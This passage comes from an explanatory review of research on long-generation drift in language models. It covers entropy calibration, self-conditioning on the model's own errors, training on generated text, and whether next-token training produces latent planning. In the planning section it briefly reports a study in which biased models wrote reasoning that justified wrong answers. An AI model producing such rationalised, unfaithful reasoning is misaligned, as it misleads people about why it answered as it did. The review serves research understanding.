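For each kind of text, they used 5,000 examples and let the models write up to 1,024 tokens.

The log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly from beginning to end, while the entropy of the models' own text started near the log loss and kept rising. This may be why Kang and colleagues found almost no gap in dialogue, where each model wrote only one turn.

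On articles and stories, entropy rose about as fast for large models as for small ones, but on code it rose more slowly for larger models.

Text quality suffers when entropy is too high or too low. In samples from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, low-entropy passages were repetitive lists or copies of training text, while medium-entropy passages read well. High-entropy passages were incoherent. One was about kiwi and included the phrase "autoimmune syrups", and another consisted of fragments of computer code.

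### Why scale helps so little

To explain these results, Cao and colleagues propose a deliberately simple model of how generated text goes wrong. In training, the model counts how often each token appears. When it generates, it picks tokens at random from those that appeared in training. If it picks one that appeared only once, it has not learned how to continue, and its entropy is higher by a fixed amount from then on.

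Let q be the chance of picking such a token at each step, and C the increase in entropy afterwards. While q × t is small, the average entropy at step t is

normal entropy + q × t × C

If q is 1 in 10,000 and C is 5 bits, entropy is 0.05 bits too high at the 100th token and about 0.5 bits too high at the 1,000th.

How quickly q falls with more training data depends on how common rare tokens are. Suppose that the token of rank i has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. With α near 1, as in Zipf's law, rare tokens together have a lot of probability. With a larger α, they have less. For m training tokens, q is proportional to

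m^(1/α − 1)

If α is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, so a thousand times as much data makes q ten times smaller. As α approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and more data barely reduces q, because a larger corpus keeps bringing in new tokens that appear only once. Real models don't derail at every rare word, but Cao and colleagues suggest that ideas and situations follow a similar pattern, so that there is always something the model has seen only once.

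They measured α for each kind of text and compared the predicted exponents with how quickly calibration error fell as models grew. Calibration error is the gap between entropy and log loss. The older model families are Pythia and Llama 2, and the newer ones are Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Older families | Newer families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
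| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

An exponent of −0.10 means that reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. Even at −0.13, it would take about 50 million times as much.

The match between theory and measurement is encouraging but doesn't prove much. The two kinds of prose have a similar α, so the evidence rests on one contrast, between prose and code, which also differ in many other ways. The formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary and works only when α is above 1, so the prediction for Wikipedia is outside its range. The prediction is also about the amount of training data, while the measurements compare models of different sizes. Cao and colleagues assume that model size and training data grow in proportion, which needn't be true within a model family.

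The measured exponents don't depend on the theory, and they are the stronger evidence that calibration in prose improves very slowly as models get larger. The difference between older and newer model families suggests that something other than size helps. Cao and colleagues guess that it is the recent practice of ending training on cleaner, less varied text, but most developers don't publish enough detail to check this.

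### Lower entropy at a price

Even large base models drift, but chatbots can write long, coherent answers because lower temperatures, truncation and post-training all keep entropy down.

Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1 to between 0.95 and 0.8 reduced entropy but raised the log loss on human text. The temperature that removed the calibration error was similar for models of different sizes, as we would expect if they drift at similar rates.

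A small example shows why lowering the temperature raises log loss. Suppose people choose one token 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, and a model has learned these probabilities perfectly. Its entropy and log loss are both 0.47 bits. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 98.8 and 1.2 percent. Entropy falls to 0.10 bits, but log loss rises to 0.65 because people still choose the second token one time in ten. Cao and colleagues measure diversity by log loss because a model can keep it low only by giving some probability to everything people write.

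Instruction tuning had the same two effects. In the Qwen2.5 family, they were stronger in larger models, and the largest tuned models overshot, so their entropy fell below their log loss. In Llama 3, however, tuning apparently increased the calibration error. Cao and colleagues suspect that their software converted text to tokens incorrectly for those models.

### Penalising tokens that lead to uncertainty

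Lowering the temperature makes every improbable token rarer, whether or not it would derail the text. Cao and colleagues propose a more selective method, which takes account of a token's future entropy, meaning the model's total uncertainty about the rest of the text if it chooses that token. Before rescaling, the adjusted probability is

(original probability)^(1 + w) × exp(−w × future entropy)

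The weight w sets the strength of the adjustment and can differ from one position to the next.

Suppose a common token has a probability of 90 percent and two unusual tokens have 5 percent each. One unusual token is harmless and has the same future entropy as the common one. The other leads to confused text and has a future entropy 20 nats higher. With w = 0.1, the harmless token's probability falls only to 4.0 percent, while the other's falls to 0.5 percent, whereas lowering the temperature would reduce both equally.

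The procedure works backwards from the last position in the text:

1. It chooses the weight at this position that gives the lowest log loss on human text.
2. It has the model generate many continuations, to measure how uncertain the rest of the text is after each possible token.
3. It trains a predictor to estimate this future entropy from the preceding text.
4. It moves back one position and uses the predictor there.

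Adjusting the model with the best weight can't raise the log loss, because a weight of zero leaves the model unchanged.

The same choice also calibrates the model, for a less obvious reason. At the best weight, a small change in w has no effect on the log loss. Cao and colleagues show that this happens only when the expected surprise over the whole text is the same whether a person or the model writes the token at this position. If that holds at every position, you can replace the human tokens with the model's own, one at a time from the end, without changing the expected surprise. The expected surprise is the log loss when all the tokens are human and the entropy of generations when they are all the model's, so the log loss and the entropy must be equal.

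The proof assumes that the predictors are accurate on new text, and any errors weaken the guarantee. The larger obstacle is the amount of computation, because the method needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary. For texts of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 10,000, that is ten million predictors, each with its own training data from repeated sampling. Cao and colleagues present the result as evidence that calibration doesn't have to reduce diversity, not as a practical tool.

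Braverman and colleagues earlier proved that a model can achieve the same thing by sharpening the distribution over whole texts, but doing this exactly is impractical. They also tried a method that looks only one token ahead and needs much less computation. It reduced perplexity by almost 20 points in long generations from an LSTM.

### Models that can see their own mistakes

Entropy doesn't show whether a model's mistakes cause further mistakes. To test whether they do, Sinha and colleagues used a task so simple that almost any failure would be a failure to sustain it over many turns. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

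Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns the best open model in this test, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The models also became less accurate from one turn to the next. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes didn't count against later turns.

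A model's accuracy might fall over many turns because the context gets longer, or because it contains mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so length was no longer much of a problem for them. As the share of errors rose, their accuracy fell steadily. Larger models were no less prone to this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning.

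This is good evidence for the fourth step of the compounding argument, because the researchers changed the errors and kept the length the same. The self-recovery that He and colleagues found was in a very different task. An article can continue well in many ways after a clumsy sentence, whereas a running total has only one right answer.

Self-conditioning may result from accurate prediction. In human writing, a wrong sum is more likely after many other wrong sums, so a model that predicts text well should give it a higher probability there. Sinha and colleagues similarly compare self-conditioning to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Models also use their own earlier answers as examples, including the wrong ones.

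Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. They also didn't refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning, so those answers may have had little influence.

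Hiding all but the most recent turns also helped models that didn't reason, though this only works when the recent turns contain everything the model needs. Asking models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, because the checks used up the context and introduced new mistakes.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, could add up 2,176 numbers this way and be right at least 80 percent of the time. If its errors were independent and it never corrected them, that would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, accuracy still falls as p^t, but slowly enough to allow very long tasks.

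Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using published notes on failed attempts by AI agents. They judged that something like it occurred in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33 percent on WebShop, an online shopping task, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. These are subjective judgements of whether an agent kept repeating its mistakes, which it may also do because the task is too hard.

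### Training on generated text

One way to address exposure bias is to train models on their own output. Scheduled sampling, an early method, randomly replaces some of the human words in the training context with the model's predictions. The model must still predict the next human word, which may no longer make sense after the replacement. Schmidt notes that this breaks with the principle of ordinary training, which is to maximise the probability of human text.

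He et al. tested two models trained at least partly without teacher forcing. One, ScratchGAN, was more accurate after its own text than after human text, so by their measure its training had removed exposure bias. But its developers acknowledged that it still wrote worse than models trained in the ordinary way.

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output. It can reward a model for recovering from mistakes, but it requires a way to score answers, and its objective isn't to match human text.

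Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, propose a method that does aim to match it, called energy-based fine-tuning:

1. The model reads part of a human text and writes several continuations, each eight tokens long.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads these and the real continuation. Its hidden states, taken from three depths in the network, serve as a list of features for each one.
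3. Each generated continuation earns a reward for having features like those of the real one, minus a penalty for being similar to the other generated ones.
4. Training makes continuations with higher scores more probable.

The penalty prevents the model from writing the same typical continuation every time. With the penalty, the score is highest when the average features of the model's continuations match the average features of human ones. In the simplest case, where continuations are one token long and each token in the vocabulary has its own feature, the score is highest when the model's probabilities equal the human ones.

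The table compares three ways of training a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100,000 programming questions and answers. The reinforcement learning rewarded programs that passed a set of tests. Feature mismatch is what energy-based fine-tuning tries to reduce. The last two columns show the percentage of benchmark problems solved with greedy decoding and within 16 sampled attempts.

| Training | Log loss | Feature mismatch | Greedy | 16 attempts |
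|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.338 | 0.361 | 48.4 | 71.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.289 | 0.315 | 48.3 | 72.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.774 | 0.442 | 53.5 | 75.2 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 0.207 | 0.258 | 54.8 | 77.1 |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems, but its log loss more than doubled. The log loss rose much less, to 0.389, when the model had ordinary fine-tuning first. With energy-based fine-tuning, which used no tests, the model solved slightly more problems and its log loss fell.

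Energy-based fine-tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning on log loss, which is surprising because ordinary fine-tuning minimises log loss directly. Jelassi and colleagues offer a partly theoretical explanation. When a model is already close to human text, matching features is roughly equivalent to reducing the KL divergence over whole continuations. But on raw code without questions, the two methods had almost the same log loss (0.499 and 0.501), even though energy-based fine-tuning solved more problems.

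The improvement in feature mismatch lasted well beyond the eight tokens used in training, but mismatch still grew with length under every method. The blog post on the method describes this growth after ordinary fine-tuning as a real calibration failure, while the paper notes that the measure would rise even for a perfect model because longer texts vary more. Jelassi and colleagues tested the method only on code and translation, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, so we don't know whether it would stop entropy from climbing over a thousand tokens of prose.

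## What counts as planning, and whether next-token training should produce it

People usually have some idea of where a sentence is going before they write it. A language model generates one token at a time, and its training scores each token separately, so it isn't obvious why the model would prepare for later tokens. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as planning, because a model can carry information about its future text without using that information to plan.

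### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea, and that representation must have two effects:

- **Forward planning.** It causes the model to write the word or idea at some point after the next token.
- **Backward planning.** It causes the model to write text that leads up to the word and makes it fit.

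Both conditions concern causes, so finding the later word in the model's hidden states isn't enough to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, but counting needs no planning. Probes can also detect information that a model never uses. To establish planning, researchers have to change the representation and see whether both the later word and the words before it change.

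A model can plan forward without planning backward. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was called, so the representation probably doesn't affect the choice of "is".

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses similar definitions and adds a test of success: the intermediate words must make the goal word more likely. For example, if a line of verse has to end in "sea", "the boat sailed out across the" is a successful lead-up, because even a reader who didn't know about the rhyme would consider "sea" a likely next word.

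Maar and colleagues also distinguish implicit plans, which exist only in hidden states, from explicit plans, which the model writes out, such as an outline or a chain of reasoning. An explicit plan becomes part of the context, so the model can follow it without having any hidden plan. But a model that writes out a plan may also have a hidden one. Maar and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues, who biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify those answers. The answer seems to have shaped the reasoning before the model wrote either.

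### Choosing "a" or "an"

Suppose that people who write "She works long hours because she is" continue with "an accountant" 70 percent of the time and "a doctor" 30 percent of the time. The correct probabilities for the next word are then 0.7 for "an" and 0.3 for "a". The probability of "accountant" after "an" is 1, as is the probability of "doctor" after "a". Multiplying the probabilities by the chain rule gives the correct 0.7 and 0.3 for the two phrases.

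A model could arrive at 0.7 in at least two ways:

- It could represent both nouns, weigh them, and give "an" the total probability of the nouns that start with a vowel sound. This is planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, since a representation of a later word affects the choice of an earlier one.
- It could have learned that "an" follows contexts like this one about 70 percent of the time. No noun needs to play any part in the calculation.

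The probabilities are identical, so nobody can use the model's output on this sentence to tell the two apart. Testing unfamiliar sentences helps a little, because a narrow association should fail on them more often, but a broad enough association would also succeed. Stronger evidence comes from changing the representation of the noun, as Hanna and Ameisen did in Qwen-3 models.

Rhymes raise the same problem. In English verse, a line ending in "true" is often followed by one ending in "you". A model could learn from this pattern to make words like "with" more probable throughout the second line, and so reach "you" without having represented it in advance.

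A model can plan in this sense without settling on one noun. Both nouns are possible until the article is randomly drawn, and the article then determines which noun appears. A model that settled on "accountant" and always wrote "an" would predict human text worse than one that kept both nouns possible.

The most likely article may not go with the most likely noun. Suppose a model correctly assigns probabilities of 0.4 to "accountant", 0.3 to "doctor" and 0.3 to "lawyer". The article "a" then has a probability of 0.6, so greedy decoding writes "a" and can no longer reach "accountant", the most likely noun. The decoding rule causes this, so it isn't evidence that the model is short-sighted.

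### What a perfect next-token predictor takes into account

Blondel and colleagues argue that next-token training can in principle produce lookahead. They start from a model that scores whole texts. Each token has an immediate score, the scores add up over the text, and the text's probability is proportional to exp(total score). To turn these scores into correct next-token probabilities, each token's score must also reflect what could come after it:

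ideal token score = immediate score + soft value of what follows

The soft value of a token is the logarithm of the sum of exp(ideal token score) over every token that could come next after it is added to the context. Each of those ideal scores includes a soft value of its own, so the calculation continues to the end of every possible text, where the soft value is zero. The probability of a token is exp(its ideal score) divided by the sum of exp(ideal score) over all tokens in the vocabulary.

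The value is "soft" because it counts every continuation. If one continuation scores far above the rest, the soft value is close to that continuation's score, but many moderately good continuations can also add up to a high value.

The choice of article makes a two-step example. Suppose "a" has a higher immediate score than "an" because it is the more common word:

| | "a" | "an" |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate score | 1.10 | 0 |
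| Score of the noun that follows | 0 ("doctor") | 1.95 ("accountant") |
| Soft value | 0 | 1.95 |
| Ideal score | 1.10 | 1.95 |
| exp(ideal score) | 3 | 7 |
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Based on the immediate scores alone, "a" would have a probability of 0.75. Adding the soft values lowers it to 0.3. If "auditor" could also follow "an", with a score of 0.69, the total for "an" would rise from 7 to 9, and its probability would rise to 9/12, or 0.75.

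Calculating soft values directly is impractical because the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Blondel and colleagues prove that training doesn't require this calculation. The lowest possible next-token loss equals the lowest possible loss for a model that scores whole texts, and the best model of each kind gives the same distribution. In human writing, the frequency of "an" already reflects the nouns that follow it, so a model that matches those frequencies has the soft values built into its probabilities.

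The result was checked with tiny models, whose vocabularies and text lengths were small enough to sum over every possible text. A next-token transformer and a whole-text transformer reached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training.

The theorem assumes that a model can give any score to any context, as if it had a huge table with a separate entry for each one, and that training fits the true distribution perfectly. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that real models fall short of this. A whole-text model uses the entire text to score it, whereas a next-token model uses only what came before and must account for all possible continuations. That may be much harder to learn, but Blondel and colleagues leave the comparison to future work.

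They also prove that the KL divergence between the two models is at most twice the number of tokens in the text times the largest error in any token's score. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the limit is 20 nats, which allows a very large difference between the models.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't show latent planning, because the split between immediate score and soft value isn't unique. In the example, we could give "an" an immediate score of log 0.7, "a" a score of log 0.3, and each noun a score of 0 after its article. The soft values would then all be zero, and the probabilities wouldn't change. The theorem shows that a perfect predictor's probabilities reflect which tokens can come later, but the network could produce those probabilities by either of the two methods described above.

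### A task that next-token training fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept that the chain rule can represent any distribution. Their concern is that training may not find the right one. They designed a simple task to demonstrate this, in which several paths lead out from one starting point, like the arms of a star. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three paths:

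- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3

The model receives the links in random order (9 1, 10 6, 8 2 and so on), along with the start (4) and the goal (7). It must write the path 4, 8, 2, 7. Each new graph has different numbers, so the model has to learn a general method.

Only the first step is difficult. The model could go to 8, 5 or 9, and the right choice depends on where each path ends. The easiest method is to work backwards from 7. The only link into 7 comes from 2, and the only link into 2 comes from 8, so the first step must be to 8.

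Teacher forcing offers a shortcut for all the other steps. When the model learns to predict 2, the correct 8 is already in its context, so it only has to find the link that starts with 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

Once the model has learned the shortcut, the later steps no longer teach it anything about finding a whole path. It has to learn the backward method from the first step alone. This is hard because a single wrong operation usually makes the answer wrong, so the model gets little feedback for a partly correct method. If the method takes four operations and the model could try ten candidates for each, there are 10,000 combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn such a task grows exponentially with the number of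 operations.

The researchers tested a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, a different kind of network. Each trained on 200,000 examples until it got them all right. On new graphs with d paths, the models were right about 1/d of the time, the same as picking a path at random. When they supplied a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, which suggests that the models had learned the shortcut.

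Two changes to the training helped. When the models had to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal, even the small ones learned the task, because no step then involves a choice. The researchers also hid the correct answer from the models' context, so they had to predict the whole path from the graph. This usually made the task too hard to learn, but models did learn it on some of the easier graphs. In those cases, GPT-2 large learned the last steps first, as we would expect if it was working backwards.

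This failure differs from compounding errors because the model goes wrong at the first uncertain step. A system that checked the model's answer and went back to try again could only keep guessing, since the model has learned nothing about which first step is right.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but didn't test, that the same thing could happen with stories. Suppose novels present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The author has to know the backstory before writing the conflict. But a model in training sees the true conflict and backstory before it predicts the resolution, so it might learn to work out resolutions without learning how to set them up.

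### Is the training objective at fault?

Blondel and colleagues reply that reaching the lowest next-token loss does involve lookahead, so a model that fails to look ahead must not have reached it. For example, a model that guesses evenly among five first steps has a loss of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, on that token, while a model that had solved the task would have a loss of zero. This is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument that training can get stuck above the minimum. We can't tell from the theorem how often that happens with real text.

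Blondel and colleagues also cite Frydenlund's 2024 study, which looked for other causes of the failure. It found several:

- **Too little information from one token.** Models failed in all 11 trials even when they only had to predict the first step, with no later steps to distract them. The shortcut can therefore do harm only by using up the training signal from the later steps.
- **Coincidences in the training data.** With 100 possible numbers and just two paths of five nodes, there are more than 10^18 possible problems. A model almost never sees the same graph with two different goals, so it can memorise accidental patterns instead of learning that the goal matters.
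- **The order of the input.** When Frydenlund kept each path's links together and put the question before the graph, ordinary next-token models succeeded in every trial.

The success with ordered input is weak evidence that the models could plan because, as Frydenlund points out in a later study, they could find the first step by looking back a fixed number of positions from the goal. The 2024 study also proved that a left-to-right transformer can represent a solution to the original task, but none of the left-to-right models learned it. A model that could read the whole input in both directions succeeded in 91 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the number of paths.

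Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then found ways to teach the task to left-to-right models. Without them, models still failed after training on 100 million examples, even on graphs with only nine nodes. Several small changes each made the task learnable:

- hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer tokens during training
- training the model to rank all the remaining nodes on the path in order
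- training on branching trees and testing on stars
- choosing the goal from anywhere along the path, and not only from the end
- mixing paths of different lengths.

Frydenlund argues that all of these give the model easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is only two steps from the start, the model needs to work back just one link. After learning that, it can learn to work back two. The shortcut is still available when the goal or the path length varies, so training can succeed without removing it.

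Another experiment raises doubts about whether the task measures planning. Models had to list the first and last node of every path before answering, and they learned the task in only 4 of 80 trials. They could identify the first nodes and put them in the right order, but they couldn't match each one with the end of its path, even though following a path involves no choice. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is piecing a path together from shuffled links.

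None of these methods worked well on larger graphs. The experiments show that next-token training can teach the task, but they used at most 5 paths of 15 nodes each, so they don't show that it teaches search efficiently.

Results also depend on which tokens the training loss covers. The original experiments scored models only on the answer. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that standard next-token models reached perfect accuracy when they also had to predict the description of the graph, with up to 50 million training examples, while models scored only on the answer still failed. This difference is relevant to base models because developers normally train them on every token of a text. But *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) again found a next-token model stuck at chance on graphs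 with five paths.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's result is best read as a warning about tasks in which only one token requires lookahead and there are no easier cases to learn from. Ordinary writing probably supplies easier cases, because some words depend only on the next noun, while others depend on the end of the sentence or on a revelation several chapters later. A model could learn short-range lookahead from the easier cases and extend it to longer ranges, though the star-graph experiments can't show how far that would go.

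### Training models to look further ahead

Some researchers have changed the training objective to reward looking ahead directly. In multi-token prediction, for example, the model predicts several future tokens at once. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) tested this method on very small star graphs, with two paths of three nodes. The model had to predict the middle node and the goal together, and it learned to work backwards from the goal. A larger transformer showed similar attention patterns on graphs with five paths.

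In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) propose latent lookahead, a method that also changes how the model generates text. They illustrate the need for it with a small Sudoku. The first empty cell could hold 1 or 3, but a later cell can only hold 3, so the first must be 1. A model that fills in the cells from left to right has to account for the later cell before it writes the first.

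At chosen points, the method works as follows:

1. Instead of writing a token, the model adds its own hidden state to the context as an extra input. It repeats this for a set number of steps.
2. In training, each of these hidden states has to predict one of the upcoming tokens. The first predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after it, and so on.
3. The hidden states can exchange information in both directions, so a guess about a later token can change the guess about the next one.
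4. The model then writes only the next token. Its other guesses stay in the context as hidden states, which later tokens can draw on.

Noci and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with pause tokens, which give the model extra steps of computation without training those steps to predict future tokens. All the models were two-layer transformers trained from scratch. ProsQA asks which of two points in a network can be reached from a given start. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

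| Training | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | ProsQA | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 | 12.5 | 80.5 | 18.5 |
| Pause tokens | 86.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 19.5 |
| Latent lookahead | 93.5 | 35.5 | 91.8 | 21.5 |

The extra computation explains part of the gain on small Sudokus, since pause tokens helped there too. Greater depth doesn't seem to explain the rest, since an ordinary 32-layer transformer solved 80 percent of them, while the two-layer model with 15 lookahead steps solved 89 percent with about as much computation. On mazes, the gain over ordinary training was about six more correct answers out of 200.

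On Sudoku and mazes, the models trained on only 1,800 to 3,600 puzzles, so ordinary training might not fall behind with far more data. When Noci and colleagues added the method while fine-tuning two small pretrained language models on mathematics and logic, results were mixed and about level with ordinary fine-tuning. They report that pretrained models seemed to have difficulty learning to look ahead this way.

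### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A model might also store information for later without any special training. Because later positions can read earlier hidden states, a computation that contributes nothing to the next token could still help with a token further on. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why hidden states might be useful later:

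- **Pre-caching.** The model computes something because it will help later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token.
- **Breadcrumbs.** The model computes something because it helps with the next token, and it happens to be useful later as well.

Wu and colleagues separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs by changing how the model learns. In ordinary training, the loss on the 50th token also changes how the network computes its hidden states at the 10th position, because the 50th position draws on them through attention. This rewards pre-caching. Their myopic training blocks this effect, so each position's computation is trained only on the loss for its own next token. Later positions can still read the earlier hidden states, so breadcrumbs remain available. The increase in loss under myopic training, which they call the myopia gap, indicates how much pre-caching helps.

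They first tried an artificial task that makes pre-caching valuable. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch that is on with probability p. The right output is x when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when it is on. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it is much easier to calculate one at each position, store it, and add up the last ten when needed.

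A model that always output zero would have a loss of 1.26 on the scale used here:

| Chance that the switch is on | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

Models trained the ordinary way solved the task, while those trained myopically hardly learned it. Probes also found the sine of the current number in the first layer of the ordinary models, before it was needed. When the switch is on only 1 percent of the time, the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a particular sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, but the model calculated and stored it anyway. So next-token training can teach a network to prepare for future tokens, even when that preparation is seldom needed.

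The effect was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained models with the smallest GPT-2 design (124 million parameters) on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier positions at all. Myopic training therefore kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context, which suggests that most of the useful information in earlier hidden states was breadcrumbs.

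The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a passage, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but it fell behind as the context grew. Another test measured how much pre-caching worsens the ordinary model's prediction of the next token. The researchers trained a new model to predict only the next token, using the ordinary model's hidden states for all earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so pre-caching had little effect on the ordinary model's next-token predictions.

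Pre-caching became more important in larger models. When Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size. These models had already had ordinary training before the experiment, so part of the gap may come from having to adapt to a new method. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, so preparing far ahead could not help much. Even the largest model is small by current standards, so the low figure for GPT-2 is a poor guide to today's models.

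*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) suggests that planning depends on the task as well as the size of the model. On a task with simple grammatical rules, information about upcoming tokens faded quickly with distance, but on a long path-finding task it remained high, even in a model trained only on next tokens.

A model can pre-cache without latent planning. A stored sine, for example, doesn't represent a goal or affect which words lead up to one. A model can also plan without pre-caching. If it represents "accountant" in order to choose "an", that representation helps with the next token, so myopic training would encourage it too. The representation would count as a breadcrumb when the model later writes "accountant". A model could therefore have a small myopia gap and still do a good deal of backward planning over short distances. Pre-caching matters more for plans that don't affect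 the text for several tokens, such as a rhyme that a model chooses at the start of a line but that affects only the second half.

Next-token training also limits the kind of planning we should expect. The text is fixed during training, so the model can't lower its loss by choosing an early word that makes later words easier to predict. It can only get better at working out where a human writer is heading. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, so its early choices affect the reward. A base model may therefore represent likely endings without favouring any of them more than its probability in human text warrants. Post-training with reinforcement learning can teach the model to steer towards endings that earn a high reward.

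## What future text can be read from a model's internal states

If a model prepares for text several words ahead, its hidden states should carry some information about that text. Researchers usually look for this information with a probe, a simple predictor that they train on hidden states. For example, they might ask whether a model has settled on the main animal in a story before it starts writing:

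1. They give the model several thousand story prompts and save its hidden state at the last token of each.
2. They let the model write the stories and record which animal appears in each one.
3. They train a probe on most of the examples to predict the animal from the saved state.
4. They test the probe on the remaining examples.

### What a probe has to beat

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In an example adapted from *Internal Planning in Language Models*, a probe reads X, a random whole number from 1 to 10, and predicts two targets. The first target is always 0, so the probe predicts it perfectly even though X carries no information about it. The second equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. X carries 1.66 bits of information about this target, but the probe predicts it correctly only half the time.

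Beating random guesses isn't enough either, because the context alone can make later text predictable. Suppose half the story prompts mention a farm and half mention a forest. After a farm prompt, the model writes about a cow 80 percent of the time and a fox 20 percent of the time, and after a forest prompt these percentages are swapped. A probe that detects only the setting can predict the animal correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, even if no hidden state represents an animal yet.

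A fairer baseline is an equally simple predictor that takes the prompt's text as input. The model computes its hidden states from the prompt, so a text-based predictor of unlimited complexity could always do at least as well as a probe. If a simple probe predicts better than an equally simple text-based predictor, the model has already done some of the computation needed to extract the information.

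Even then, the model may not use the information, since later positions might get it from somewhere else or never read it. The only way to find out is to change the hidden state and see whether the model's output changes.

### The next few tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a single hidden state reveals about the next four tokens. It used GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the state at "in" must help the model write "New", but it might also carry information about "York".

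One way to predict future text from a hidden state is a linear probe, which computes each prediction as a weighted sum of the numbers in that state. Another is to copy the hidden state into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as a request to hear more about something, and let the model continue. If the model then writes "New York", the copied state probably supplied that information. This second method worked much better when ten vectors trained for the purpose replaced the unrelated prompt.

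With the trained vectors, the method correctly predicted the second token ahead more than 48 percent of the time. Linear probes reached about 25 percent accuracy at the layer where the trained vectors worked best, and a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, reached 20.1 percent. Information about the second token ahead was clearest in the middle layers, while information about the next token was clearest in the last layer.

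The 48 percent figure probably overstates how much the hidden state contained. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable passages. Unlike the linear probes, the model also received the tokens in between, so it already had "New" in its context when it had to produce "York".

Accuracy also depended on how predictable the text was. It was 95 percent when GPT-J gave its next token a probability above 0.9, but 26 percent when that probability was below 0.3. In one example, the state at the end of "Marty McFly from" yielded "Back to the Future". The film's title is easy to guess from the character's name, so a stored association between the two explains this result as well as a plan does.

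### The next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to recover a whole paragraph before the model had written any of it. They used a Llama 3.2 assistant with 3 billion parameters and took its hidden states at the blank line between two paragraphs. They turned these states into text in two ways:

- **Copying.** They put the states into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty context and let it write.
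- **Linear map.** They trained a linear map from the states to an embedding of the next paragraph, then used an existing decoder to turn the embedding into text.

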